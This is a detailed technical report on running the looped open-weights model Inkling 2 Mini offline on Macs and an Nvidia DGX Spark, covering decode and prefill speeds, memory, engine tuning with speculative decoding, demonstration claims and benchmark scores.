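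The slowdown is larger than bandwidth can explain. Reading the additional cache should take less than half a millisecond per token if eight of the passes are global, but the time per token rose by almost six milliseconds. The rest must come from the calculations on the cache or from a lower acceptance rate at that length. Hardware Corner measured a smaller drop over the same range with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on an M5 Max MacBook Pro, from 65.9 to 54.9 tokens per second, or 17 percent.

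Draft models matter most for the slowest result in the table, from an M5 Pro Mac mini that ran without one. No user has published Inkling 2 Mini's speed on the same Mac with and without a draft model. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) lists speeds for Qwen4 35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model. The best speeds on M5 Max chips with 64 GB are 123.9 tokens per second without speculative decoding and 166.8 with it, a gain of 35 percent. The same gain would raise the Mac mini from 30 to 40 tokens per second, or 40 percent of its ceiling. The M4 Pro and the M3 Max reach 45 percent, so the missing draft model probably explains most of the Mac mini's shortfall.

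The M5 Ultra user also had a draft model, so drafting can explain EXO's lead only if EXO used it better or tested it on more predictable text. The M3 Max was 25 percent faster with the longer prompt, even though longer context should slow it down, and RigBase attributes this to the acceptance rate. A difference of that size between two single runs may therefore have nothing to do with the engine or the hardware.

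The engine is the most likely cause of the remaining difference in speed. RigBase's results for Qwen4 with 4-bit files on M5 Max chips range from 75 to 166.8 tokens per second. The slowest used an MLX file without drafting, and the fastest without drafting was 65 percent faster. EXO's first version of the Mini ran at only 30 tokens per second, at most 16 percent of the ceiling for the official files, so it must have spent most of its time on something other than reading weights. Similarly, the user's M5 Ultra has three times the bandwidth of the M3 Max but was only 12 percent faster at the same context length. The larger file accounts for some of this, but the user also had an older version of oMLX, which may have lacked improvements for the looped layers.

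### Whether EXO's figures are believable

The M4 Pro and the M3 Max ran the same 4-bit file with drafting in oMLX. The M3 Max has 47 percent more bandwidth and was 47 percent faster with about 1,000 tokens of context. If speed kept rising in proportion to bandwidth, an M5 Max would reach about 91 tokens per second, or 114 based on the M3 Max's faster run. An M5 Ultra would reach between 183 and 229.

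Two comparisons with other models give similar speeds for the Mini on the M5 Max. In AI-Radar's *Inference Benchmarks*, a Qwen 3.5 model with about 3 billion active parameters reached 134.5 tokens per second on a 16-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Max and 80.3 on one with an M3 Max. Multiplying the Mini's M3 Max speeds by the same ratio gives 100 to 125 tokens per second. RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026) lists Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B at 177 tokens per second on the same chip and memory size as EXO's MacBook. Ornith also has about 3 billion active parameters, while the Mini uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting repeats, so the Mini should run at about 98 tokens per second.

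EXO's 125 is therefore at the top of the range predicted from the user results, and believable for a favourable prompt. Its 210 on the M5 Ultra is also within the predicted range, but that prediction is less certain because large chips often use their bandwidth less efficiently. EXO's M5 Ultra was only 1.7 times as fast as its M5 Max, although the Ultra should have twice the bandwidth.

Nobody outside the two companies has confirmed either figure. EXO called its software an upcoming engine for Apple silicon, and RigBase found no code or write-up for it on 21 November. There was still no sign of a public release in early December. Until EXO releases it, M5 Max owners can expect speeds closer to 100 than 125, and lower speeds with long documents.

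### How long a coding agent takes

Suppose a coding agent gives the Mini 30,000 tokens of code and instructions, and the Mini writes 2,000 tokens, including its chain of thought. The times in the table come from dividing the input tokens by the published prefill speed and the output tokens by the published decode speed.

| Mac | Reading 30,000 tokens | Writing 2,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
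| M5 Ultra, EXO's figures | 8 s | 10 s | 18 s |
| M5 Max, EXO's figures | 17 s | 16 s | 33 s |
| M5 Ultra, user's figures at 32,000 tokens | 10 s | 36 s | 46 s |
| M3 Max, user's figures at 4,096 tokens | 33 s | 27 s | about 1 minute |
| M5 Pro Mac mini, user's figures at 512 tokens | no prefill speed available | 67 s | more than 67 s |

Only the user's M5 Ultra figures come from a context as long as the example's. If the M3 Max slowed by a third at that length, as the M5 Ultra did, writing would take about 40 seconds instead of 27.

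On the M3 Max, reading the prompt takes as long as writing the reply. According to Apple, M5 chips read prompts faster because they have dedicated hardware for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in prefill (reading the prompt), and MLX can use it. EXO's M5 Max read the prompt nearly twice as fast as the M3 Max, with the same number of graphics cores. AI-Radar found a bigger difference at long contexts. With 65,000 tokens of context, a dense 27-billion-parameter model wrote 19.6 tokens per second on the M5 Max and 6.8 on the M3 Max.

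An agent usually needs many requests for one task, and each request contains all the earlier text plus something new. Suppose the 30,000 tokens arrive in ten equal steps. If the engine keeps the KV cache between requests, it reads each token once, which takes the M3 Max 33 seconds in total. If it starts over each time, it reads 3,000 tokens, then 6,000, and so on up to 30,000. That adds up to 165,000 tokens, or three minutes of waiting, not counting the time the Mini spends writing. A long pause before every step, even when little text has been added, is a sign that the engine isn't reusing the cache.

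Several agents can share one Mac, but each gets slower replies. In oMLX, the M3 Max produced a total of 75 tokens per second for two simultaneous requests and 98 for four, or about 25 each with four.

### 32 GB MacBooks, battery life and heat

Most user results don't identify the computer. As RigBase explains, uploads to oMLX's site record the chip and memory but not whether the machine is a MacBook, Mac mini or Mac Studio. The M3 Max results almost certainly come from a laptop, because Apple sold that chip only in the MacBook Pro. They are the best user evidence of how fast Inkling 2 Mini runs on a MacBook, but that machine had 128 GB of memory.

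No one appears to have published the Mini's speed on a Mac with 32 GB of memory, the lab's minimum. The next table gives estimates based on memory bandwidth, assuming the same speed per GB/s as on the M4 Pro and M3 Max. The estimates are for oMLX with the 4-bit file, a draft model and a short prompt.

| Chip available with 32 GB | Bandwidth | Estimated decode speed |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | 120 GB/s | 18 tokens/s |
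| M5 | 153 GB/s | 23 tokens/s |
| M1 Pro, M2 Pro | 200 GB/s | 30 tokens/s |
| M1 Max, M2 Max | 400 GB/s | 60 tokens/s |

An old MacBook Pro with a Max chip could thus decode more than twice as fast as a new MacBook with a basic M5. But it would not have the same advantage in prefill, because the older chips lack the M5's matrix hardware.

These estimates are probably optimistic, since they assume that everything fits comfortably in memory. On a 32 GB M5, a 4-bit file of Qwen4 reached only 20.9 tokens per second, half the speed expected from the M5 Pro's result. A 3-bit file reached 44.4 on a 32 GB M4, although that chip has less bandwidth. Ornith, which is the same size as Qwen4, needed 24.93 GB at its peak in oMLX, around the graphics limit of a 32 GB Mac. A shortage of memory is therefore the most likely reason for the slow M5 result, though drafting may also take longer on a small chip.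 Qwen4 has about a third more weights than the Mini, whose peak of 22.45 GB leaves a little more room, but a long context could push the Mini over the limit too. If the Mini runs much slower than the table's estimates, a smaller file is the first thing to try.

No one has published measurements of battery life, heat or slowdown for the Mini on a MacBook either. Decoding keeps the memory and graphics processor constantly busy, so the battery will drain much faster than in ordinary office work. A 14-inch MacBook Pro has a battery of about 72 watt-hours. If the whole laptop drew 50 watts, a guess for a Pro or Max chip under load, it would run for less than an hour and a half.

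The published speeds don't show the effect of heat because the tests are short. The M3 Max took 4.4 seconds to process the longer test prompt, while an agent can keep the chip busy for an hour. A MacBook Pro has fans, but the MacBook Air, which Apple also sells with 32 GB of memory, has none and slows down when it gets too hot. Owners can check for any slowdown by running the same prompt in Ollama with `--verbose` at the start of a session and again after half an hour of continuous work.

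## Running it on a DGX Spark

With a well-tuned engine, a DGX Spark generates about 100 tokens per second with Inkling 2 Mini and has most of its memory free. An M4 Pro Mac has the same memory bandwidth, but its best published speed with this model is 40.6 tokens per second. Much of the difference comes from software that owners have adapted to the Spark's GB10 chip.

### The hardware and its price

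The GB10 chip combines a 20-core Arm CPU with an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. The DGX Spark comes with a Linux desktop and Nvidia's AI software, according to Bole and Bierneni's *Playing with the new NVIDIA DGX Spark*. Nvidia's RTX Spark is a separate line of Windows PCs with up to 128 GB of unified memory (Walker, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*).

The DGX Spark originally came with 128 GB of memory. Since 23 October 2026, a 64 GB version has also been available, starting at $4,999. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) describes the two as otherwise identical. Both have a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, so the Mini should run equally fast on either.

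The 64 GB version exists because memory has become expensive. *英伟达推出64GB版DGX Spark，内存砍半，4999美元起售* (李) reports that Nvidia launched its own 128 GB model at $3,999 in 2025, then raised the price to $4,699 in February 2026 and $6,950 in October. A 64 GB machine now costs $1,000 more than a 128 GB one did at launch. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) also attributes the halved memory to Nvidia's difficulty in holding the original price. When the 64 GB version was announced, 128 GB machines were selling for $7,000 to $9,000, according to *Érkezik az Nvidia olcsóbb DGX Spark platformja* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026).

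Acer, ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HP and MSI sell the 64 GB version under their own names, but Nvidia doesn't sell it. These computers use the same chip, so they differ mainly in cooling, power supply and storage. *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points* (Geerling) reports that Dell's machine is quieter than Nvidia's and less likely to slow down from heat. It also has a 280-watt power supply instead of a 240-watt one, and a power light, which Nvidia's lacks. *HP ZGX Nano G1n Review* (Funk, 2026) praises the cooling of HP's model. Good cooling matters for coding agents, which can keep the chip busy for hours.

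### What NVFP4 circuits are good for

The GB10 can multiply NVFP4 numbers without first expanding them to 16 bits. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *SM121 CUTLASS Kernel Optimization Results*, reports 356 trillion operations per second for a large NVFP4 matrix multiplication. That is about 71 percent of the chip's peak speed without skipping zeros, and nearly twice the 188 trillion reached in an 8-bit format in the same tests. The kind of multiplications used in mixture-of-experts models reached only 120 to 154 trillion, probably because each expert processes fewer tokens at a time.

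The measured 356 trillion operations show that NVFP4 code can work on this chip. Another forum post, *DGX Spark*, claims it never will, because the chip lacks an instruction for converting numbers to the 4-bit format. The missing instruction could still add some time, since an engine has to convert its intermediate results in several steps before multiplying them in NVFP4.

Fast 4-bit arithmetic mainly speeds up prefill, since decode for one user depends on bandwidth.

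### Using the rest of the memory

A machine sold with 128 GB of memory has about 137 GB in the units used for file sizes. If the Mini's weights take 20 GB and Linux and other programs take, say, 10 GB, 107 GB remains. By the lower cache estimate, a million-token context takes 33 GB and a 131,072-token context takes 4.5 GB.

| | 128 GB version | 64 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left after the weights and 10 GB for the system | 107 GB | 39 GB |
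| Contexts of one million tokens | 3 | 1 |
| Contexts of 131,072 tokens | 23 | 8 |

Prefill speed, like memory, limits such long contexts. At the speed Anand measured for a 32,000-token prompt, reading a million tokens would take five minutes, and the real wait would be longer because prefill slows as the context grows.

The spare memory can also hold a second model, so the user can switch between them without reloading. Anand's machine keeps Qwen3.8-27B loaded alongside the Mini. An idle model takes up memory but uses no bandwidth. If both models generate text at once, they share the 273 GB/s of bandwidth and each runs slower.

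To fit a second model, the owner has to lower vLLM's `--gpu-memory-utilization` setting. vLLM normally reserves around 90 percent of the memory when it starts and gives the KV cache whatever the weights don't need. This is sensible on a server with many users, but on a DGX Spark it takes memory from the operating system and any other model.

Anand's setup for the Mini uses 36 percent of the memory, or about 49 GB, and 29 GB of that remains after the weights are loaded. By the estimate above, the caches for four requests with full 131,072-token contexts need 18 GB, so there is more than enough memory for four simultaneous users. On a 64 GB machine, the same 49 GB would leave less than 20 GB for the system and the second model, so the owner would have to accept shorter contexts or fewer requests at once.

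Loading can temporarily need more memory than running. As an engine reads a file, Linux may keep the parts it has read in memory, so the same weights briefly exist twice in one pool. When Suiche loaded the much larger Inkling-Small onto two linked machines, this reduced free memory to between 4 and 5 GiB, and a monitoring program stopped the engine. After a patch that released each part of the file after use, the model loaded in three and a half minutes. The Mini's second copy would take at most 20 GB, which a 128 GB machine has ample room for. It could be a problem on a 64 GB machine that already has another model loaded.

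Larger models make better use of the hardware. vLLM (2026) demonstrated the machine with Nemotron-3-Super, one of Nvidia's large NVFP4 models. According to *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), owners can now link up to eight DGX Sparks to run models that don't fit on one. There is little reason to link machines for the Mini. 李 reports that in Nvidia's test, Qwen3.8 27B ran at most 1.7 times as fast on two linked 64 GB machines as on one. The Mini would probably gain less, because it has less work per layer to divide and the machines would have to exchange results in all 48 layer applications.

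### Anand's tuning of vLLM

After trying the Mini on a GB10 machine in November 2026, Anand set out to make it faster under three conditions. The engine had to remain vLLM, Qwen3.8-27B had to stay loaded, and the Mini had to keep its 131,072-token context. The work took a few days and resulted in five changes, which fall into four areas:

- **vLLM's settings** determine, among other things, how much of a prompt the engine processes at once.
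- **Speculative decoding** uses the Mini's DSpark draft model.
- **CUDA graphs** are recorded sequences of operations that the graphics processor can run after a single command. Without them, the CPU has to start every operation separately.
- **Kernels** are the small programs that run on the graphics processor. Anand worked on the ones that do the arithmetic for the Mini's experts.

CUDA graphs are particularly useful for a looped model because every pass through a layer needs its own operations. If each of the 48 layer applications takes 15 operations, and each operation takes 5 microseconds to start, then without CUDA graphs the starts would add 3.6 milliseconds to each step. Reading the weights for one token takes about 24 milliseconds on this machine, so the added time would noticeably slow the engine.

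Kernels written for Nvidia's larger chips often don't suit the GB10. In the forum tests of NVFP4, the SGLang engine's default kernels for experts failed because they needed about 147 KB of fast shared memory and the GB10 has only 101 KB available. Splitting the work into smaller pieces fixed this. In a comparison on four linked machines, the adapted settings made another model, GLM-4.7, 6.3 percent faster.

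Gains can be much larger when the initial setup is slow. The forum guide *DGX Spark* reports 13.3 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a standard vLLM package and 48.6 after the guide's author added kernels built for the GB10, which is 3.65 times as fast on the same hardware. A slow first result on a DGX Spark is therefore more likely to be due to the software package than the machine.

Anand reached 101 tokens per second for one request. Two other recipes were slightly faster on the same benchmark, which the user tonyd2wild published.

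| Recipe | Engine | One request, tokens/s | Four requests in total, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | vLLM | 101 | 195.7 |
| tonyd2wild | TensorFold | 105.5 | below 195.7 |
| knapcio | SGLang | 112.0 | not stated |

SGLang leads vLLM by 11 percent, and TensorFold leads it by 4 percent. Differences this small could change with the next software update. Someone running several agents would be better off with Anand's setup than with TensorFold. Anand knows of no faster vLLM result for a single request on this benchmark.

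Prefill has more room for improvement. Reading a 32,000-token prompt takes about 350 trillion operations, not counting attention, at two operations for each of the 5.4 billion weight activations per token. The first token appeared after 9.7 seconds, so the chip performed about 36 trillion useful operations per second, less than a third of the rate of the slowest expert multiplication in the forum tests.

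### How one request exceeds the bandwidth ceiling

Plain decoding on this machine has an estimated ceiling of 42 tokens per second. Anand's setup can exceed that because the main model checks several drafted tokens each time it reads the weights. To reach 101 tokens per second, the setup must keep an average of at least 2.4 tokens per step.

The real number is probably higher, since checking eight tokens requires more experts than writing one. If the router chose experts at random, each step would read 16.6 GB, which takes at least 61 milliseconds. To reach 101 tokens per second, each step would have to produce about 6.2 tokens, which means the main model would accept just over five of the seven proposals on average. Because a rejection also discards every proposal after it, each proposal the main model reaches would need about a 92 percent chance of passing. That is plausible for very predictable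 code but not for most text. The engine probably reads less than 16.6 GB, either because neighbouring tokens use many of the same experts or because the shared weights take up less space than estimated.

Drafting adds almost no delay before a reply starts. EconoTimes reports that in Nvidia's test of Nemotron-3.5 Lightning on a 64 GB DGX Spark, a DSpark draft model increased the median time to the first token by at most 2.1 milliseconds.

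### Why four requests produce more than one

With four requests running at once, Anand's setup generated about 49 tokens per second for each. Each user waits longer than they would alone, but the machine's total output per second nearly doubles.

The engine combines the four requests into one step and reads each weight it needs only once. Each step checks eight tokens per request, or 32 in total. The next table uses the earlier estimate, assuming experts are chosen at random.

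| | One request | Four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked per step | 8 | 32 |
| Experts read per layer | 52 | 112 |
| Data read per step | 16.6 GB | 30.4 GB |

A step for four requests reads 1.8 times as much data as a step for one and produces four times as many tokens, so the total speed should rise by a factor of 2.2. Anand measured a factor of 1.9. The difference could come from the extra arithmetic and from the KV caches, which the engine has to read separately for each request.

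One person can send several requests at once without trying to, because coding agents often start helpers that work on separate parts of a task, and each helper sends its own requests to the model.

### How far engines fall short of the ceiling

The best comparison of engines on this machine used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rather than Inkling 2 Mini. In August 2026, *Day 11｜地端 AI 三大推論引擎綜合評測* (ivanusto, 2026) tested that model on one DGX Spark with llama.cpp, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. All three engines used the same 4-bit format and a context of 32,768 tokens, and none used a draft model.

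| | llama.cpp | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one request, tokens/s | 60.6 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| Share of the bandwidth ceiling | 79.8% | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Prefill, 8,192-token prompt, tokens/s | 1,852 | 3,548 | 6,278 |
| Total output, 1 request, tokens/s | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Total output, 4 requests, tokens/s | 48.3 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| Total output, 8 requests, tokens/s | 51.7 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
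| Total output, 32 requests, tokens/s | 67.7 | 126.0 | 115.1 |

The rows for total output come from a separate test that sent requests to each engine over a network connection and included the time to read the prompts, so their figures for one request are lower than the decode speeds.

In the decode test, llama.cpp came closest to the ceiling because it does little besides the calculation itself. The other two are built to serve many users and have a fixed overhead in every step, which isn't shared when there is only one request. With four requests, vLLM's total throughput was already a third higher than llama.cpp's, and with 32 it was nearly double.

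More simultaneous requests also mean longer waits. In vLLM, 99 percent of replies started within 3.9 seconds with eight requests and within 16.2 seconds with 32. ivanusto considers eight requests the practical limit for one machine, at 10 to 12 tokens per second for each user.

If the same shares held for the Mini, plain decoding would run at about 19 tokens per second in vLLM and 34 in llama.cpp. Anand's 101 tokens per second is more than five times the vLLM figure. Drafting helps an engine like vLLM because each step spreads both the reading of weights and the fixed costs over several tokens. ivanusto recommends llama.cpp for one person and vLLM for agents or groups, but for the Mini, vLLM with a working draft model is probably better for one person too.

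Ollama also runs on the DGX Spark and is still the easiest way to try the model. In ivanusto's test, Ollama decoded gpt-oss-120b at 39.2 tokens per second, against 55.6 for a self-compiled llama.cpp measured the same way. Part of the gap came from Ollama's file, which stored the attention layers in BF16. Switching to a file with 8-bit attention raised the speed by 19 percent. The rest came from Ollama's program, and replacing it with a version of llama.cpp compiled for the GB10 added another 19 percent. Changing the engine's settings made almost no difference.

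The first of these gains supports the earlier estimate that the Mini would decode faster if the weights outside its experts used fewer than 16 bits each.

By default, Ollama handled only one request at a time in this test. Eight simultaneous requests queued, and some took 34 seconds to return their first token. For an agent with helpers, it is better to raise `OLLAMA_NUM_PARALLEL` or use vLLM.

### DGX Spark or Mac

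The DGX Spark is much closer to high-end Macs in measured speed than in memory bandwidth. The M5 Max has more than twice its bandwidth, and the M5 Ultra has about four and a half times as much. The table uses the Mac results that RigBase collected, including EXO Labs' unconfirmed figures.

| | DGX Spark | MacBook Pro, M5 Max | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 614 GB/s | about 1,228 GB/s |
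| Reading a 32,000-token prompt | 9.7 s | 18 s (EXO) | 11 s (user), 9 s (EXO) |
| Decode, one request, tokens/s | 101 to 112 | 125 (EXO) | 56 to 83 (user), 210 (EXO) |
| Memory | 64 or 128 GB | 48 GB in EXO's test | 96 GB in both tests |
| Works on battery | no | yes | no |

The DGX Spark reads prompts about as fast as a much more powerful Mac Studio and nearly twice as fast as EXO's MacBook Pro. This suits coding agents, which read far more than they write. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000, the DGX Spark would take about 29 seconds, compared with 33 for EXO's M5 Max and 46 for the user's M5 Ultra. The DGX Spark estimate is somewhat optimistic if its 101 tokens per second came from short prompts.

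The M4 Pro is a better comparison for decode speed, because both machines have 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth and both tests used a draft model. The DGX Spark was 2.5 times as fast. Its GB10 chip has far more computing power, so checking drafted tokens adds less time than it does on a small Mac chip. Anand also tuned the software specifically for the DGX Spark, while the M4 Pro user ran a general-purpose engine, and the two tests used different prompts.

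The Mac's advantage in decode depends on software that EXO Labs hasn't released. If other users can reproduce its figures, an M5 Ultra will write about twice as fast as a DGX Spark. With current software, the DGX Spark is faster for a single request than any Mac in the user results. It is also better at serving several requests at once. With four, it wrote twice as many tokens per second as the M3 Max, the only Mac with a published result for four requests.

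The DGX Spark is small enough to carry in a bag, but it has no battery or screen, so only a MacBook is suitable for use away from a desk. The Spark draws power over USB-C from an external supply, and LMSYS (2025) warns that the cable is easy to pull out by accident. An owner can leave the Spark at home and send it requests from a laptop, but the laptop then needs a network connection.

Someone who already owns a MacBook with 32 GB of memory can run the Mini at no extra cost, whereas a DGX Spark costs at least $4,999. Even when a 128 GB machine cost a little over $4,000, Geerling considered it poor value for running large models compared with a Mac Studio. Geerling saw it as a tool for developers who write software for Nvidia's servers and want the same environment on their desks.

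A DGX Spark is hard to justify as a way to save money on hosted use. The Mini cost $0.59 per task in the Intelligence Index at the lab's hosted prices, so the Spark's $4,999 price would pay for about 8,500 tasks. At 152,000 tokens per task, a Spark running nonstop would need about five months to complete that many one at a time, or two and a half months if it always ran four at once. These estimates exclude the cost of electricity and the time spent reading prompts.

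## What the model did offline and what it loses without a connection

Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Mini with programs that the model wrote on a MacBook without an internet connection. These demonstrations show that it can do useful work offline, but each is a single result on a task the lab chose. Benchmarks measure its ability better, but the model can search the web in some of them, and those scores don't apply to an offline laptop.

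### The flight simulator

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab took the model on a flight, where the lab says it built a playable flight simulator "in a few minutes". The model ran in airplane mode on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory. The lab's page has a video of the session and a copy of the simulator that visitors can play in a desktop browser. Most of the video runs at 15 times real speed, with a timer showing the real time.

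The playable copy is the strongest evidence, because anyone can check that the program works. But it can't show whether somebody corrected the code by hand.

The task suits the model well. Browser games are common on the web, so the training data probably included many similar programs. A flight simulator also needs few facts. The program looks successful if the plane takes off and turns, and few players would notice a wrong formula for lift.

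The text beside the video gives the machine and the playback speed, but not the prompt, the inference engine or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a lab can simply show its best one. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

The lab labels the video "PlaneBench", but one recording isn't enough to tell whether a model produces a working simulator every time or only 30 percent of the time. At a 30 percent success rate, a model has an 83 percent chance of producing at least one working simulator in five attempts.

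The lab also doesn't say whether the simulator uses a graphics library. Many 3D browser games load one from the internet, but in airplane mode the library would have to be on the laptop already, or the model would have to write the graphics code itself, which is harder.

### Whether a few minutes is enough

The model's speed limits how long the program can be. The only published speed for an M5 Pro is 30 tokens per second, without a draft model. With a draft model, RigBase's results for an M3 Max were 59.5 and 74.5 tokens per second on Python code. Those results suggest 46 to 57 tokens per second on the M5 Pro after adjusting for its lower memory bandwidth.

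| Assumed speed | Tokens in 3 minutes | Tokens in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 5,400 | 9,000 |
| 46 tokens/s | 8,300 | 13,800 |
| 57 tokens/s | 10,300 | 17,100 |

A line of JavaScript, the language of browser games, takes roughly 10 tokens. A simple flight simulator might have 300 to 600 lines, or 3,000 to 6,000 tokens. The model could write a program of that size within three minutes, except for the longest at the slowest speed. The lab's claim is therefore plausible even without special software.

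The arithmetic also shows that the job was small. In a five-minute session at 46 tokens per second, a 6,000-token program leaves fewer than 8,000 tokens for the chain of thought and any corrections. The web game in Caveman's test used 336,715 tokens, which would take about one and a half to three hours on the M5 Pro. A few minutes is realistic for a short program that works almost immediately, but not for a project that needs repeated testing and repair.

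### The pixel town

Constantin describes another demonstration in which the model, running on one offline MacBook, controlled all 20 villagers of a pixel-art town. The model had also written the program for the town.

Running the villagers presumably means asking the model what each of them does or says next. That takes many short requests, whereas the simulator needed one long piece of writing. If each villager's turn takes 50 tokens, a round for all 20 takes 1,000 tokens, or about 22 seconds at 46 tokens per second. Handling several requests at once would shorten this. If the model first wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each villager, a round would take about four minutes. A lively town is possible only if the model does very little reasoning for each turn or the program handles most of the villagers' movements without it.

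Memory is less of a problem. If each of the 20 villagers has a separate context of 2,000 tokens, the contexts together need about 4.7 GB by the lower cache estimate, which a 48 GB MacBook can hold alongside the weights.

The demonstration shows that a laptop can serve many small requests from one program, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the villagers. A useful test would check whether they remember earlier conversations, keep to their plans, and still behave sensibly after an hour. Constantin gives no such results and doesn't say how much memory the MacBook had.

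### EXO Labs' weather app and the lack of repeats

EXO Labs reportedly had the Mini build a native weather app (one written for the operating system instead of a browser) 1.8 times faster than Anthropic's hosted model Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is very weak evidence, because no prompt, code or timings seem to be available and EXO has an interest in a good result. The test would also compare only speed, and the Mini could have finished first because it wrote a simpler app or because Sonnet spent longer reasoning and checking its work. The Mini could write such an app offline, but the app would need a connection to fetch the forecast.

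Independent repeats of these demonstrations are hard to find, though the flight simulator would be easy to repeat. An owner could turn off Wi-Fi, give the model the same short request ten times and count the playable results. If all ten were playable, the owner could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is above 74 percent. Other users would learn more from the published prompt and all ten programs than from another video.

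### Coding scores

Benchmarks avoid the problem of selection because they count failures too. The lab's two main results are for programming:

| Test | Inkling 2 Mini | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 48.2% of tasks resolved | the lab |
| SWE-bench Pro v2, hard set of 51 tasks | 77.9% of tasks resolved | the lab |

TrustList notes that the scores on the model card come from the lab's own runs. Unsloth repeats both figures and calls the Mini the strongest agentic model for its size, but didn't run the tests itself. The lab also reports 46.5 percent on Vals Index v2.2, a composite of several tests, and says this is the best result of any open-weights model under 100 billion parameters.

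The 77.9 percent score is less precise than it looks. It can't come from a single run, since 39 successes out of 51 would be 76.5 percent and 40 would be 78.4 percent. The smallest number of complete runs that fits is four, with 159 successes in 204 attempts. Averaging over several runs reduces the effect of luck within each task, but with only 51 tasks, a different selection of similar ones could move the score by up to about 11 points in either direction. The set's name doesn't show how hard it is compared with other tests, as the Mini did much better on it than on DeepSWE.

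The results should apply to the official 20 GB files, because the lab trained the model in the same low-bit formats and uses them for its hosted service. Smaller files may score lower.

Precision also affects the comparison with Qwen3.8 27B, the Mini's closest rival. The lab reports that the Mini scores higher than Qwen on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro v2 but lower on some other coding benchmarks, and warns that evaluation setups vary by model. If the lab's Qwen scores come from a 16-bit version, its weights take up 54 GB, too much for a 48 GB MacBook. That MacBook would need a compressed Qwen, which may be less accurate, but could run the Mini at the precision the lab tested. The published scores could therefore understate how well the Mini compares with Qwen on a laptop.

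The Mini did worse in Botmonster Tech's independent test, where it edited no files and ranked below Qwen. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, all run with a particular agent program and settings. A user with a different agent can get a much worse result if, for example, the model formats its tool calls in a way that the agent doesn't accept. One failed test doesn't refute the benchmark, but it is a good reason to try the Mini on a familiar project before relying on it during a flight.

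Code that resolves a benchmark task may still not be code that a team would accept. The larger Inkling 2 Small resolved 72.1 percent of DeepSWE tasks, but Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it scored only 25 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. The tasks differ as well, but the gap suggests that much of the Mini's successful code would still need revision.

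The lab's most surprising coding result is on PMPP-Hard, where the Mini comes close to Inkling 2 Small, a model with 22 times as many parameters. In this benchmark, a model has to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task includes nearly all the information needed to solve it, and careful reasoning, which the loop is meant to improve, leads to better solutions.

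### The independent rating

The Mini's score of 20 on the Intelligence Index comes from an outside tester and covers more than programming. The score appeared on 20 November without a version number, but it is almost certainly from version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced on 27 October. The table compares it with the leading models on the day version 5 came out and with some smaller models.

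| Model | Score | Weights at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | closed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | not yet released |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | not yet released |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | closed |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | open |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | open |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 | open |

The leading models scored nearly three times as high as the Mini, and newer ones have since raised the top score. The Mini is among the best models for its size, but a user without a connection loses access to much more capable ones.

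The index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally, so coding, the Mini's main strength, is only a quarter of the score. About a fifth of the score depends on stored facts. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts for 15 percent, and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam, adds another 5. In AA-Omniscience, two-thirds of the weight is for correct answers and one-third is for avoiding false ones.

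Artificial Analysis reports that the Mini costs $0.59 per task at the lab's hosted prices, against $3.53 for Qwen3.8 27B. This difference disappears when both models run on a laptop the user already owns. Of the Mini's hosted cost, less than $0.08 is for the 152,000 tokens it writes per task, at $0.50 per million output tokens. Nearly all the remaining $0.51 must be for input. That amount would cover about 3.4 million input tokens at the standard price of $0.15 per million, or about 34 million at the $0.015 price for text already in the server's cache.

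The input is so large because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step. A laptop engine that discards its KV cache between steps would have to process at least 3.4 million tokens per task, which would take more than an hour at the M3 Max's measured prefill speed of about 900 tokens per second.

### Why more loops don't add facts

The Mini's loop reuses the same weights, so it gives the model more processing steps without adding parameters. Thinking Machines Lab says that looping improves reasoning but doesn't let the model store more facts, because how much a model knows depends mostly on its total number of parameters.

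In the lab's research model with an adjustable number of loops, more loops improved the scores on GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2. In GraphWalks BFS, the prompt contains a long list of connections between points, and the model has to find which points are reachable in a given number of steps. In MRCR v2, several similar passages are hidden in a long conversation, and the model has to return a particular one. In both tests, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer.

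More passes through the layers didn't help on AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA Verified, where the prompt contains only a question. If the weights don't contain the name of a minor official from the 1920s, another pass can't produce it. More passes also didn't help on SimpleVQA or WorldVQA, which ask factual questions about pictures. An offline user can therefore expect the Mini to describe a photo of a building fairly well, but not necessarily to identify the building.

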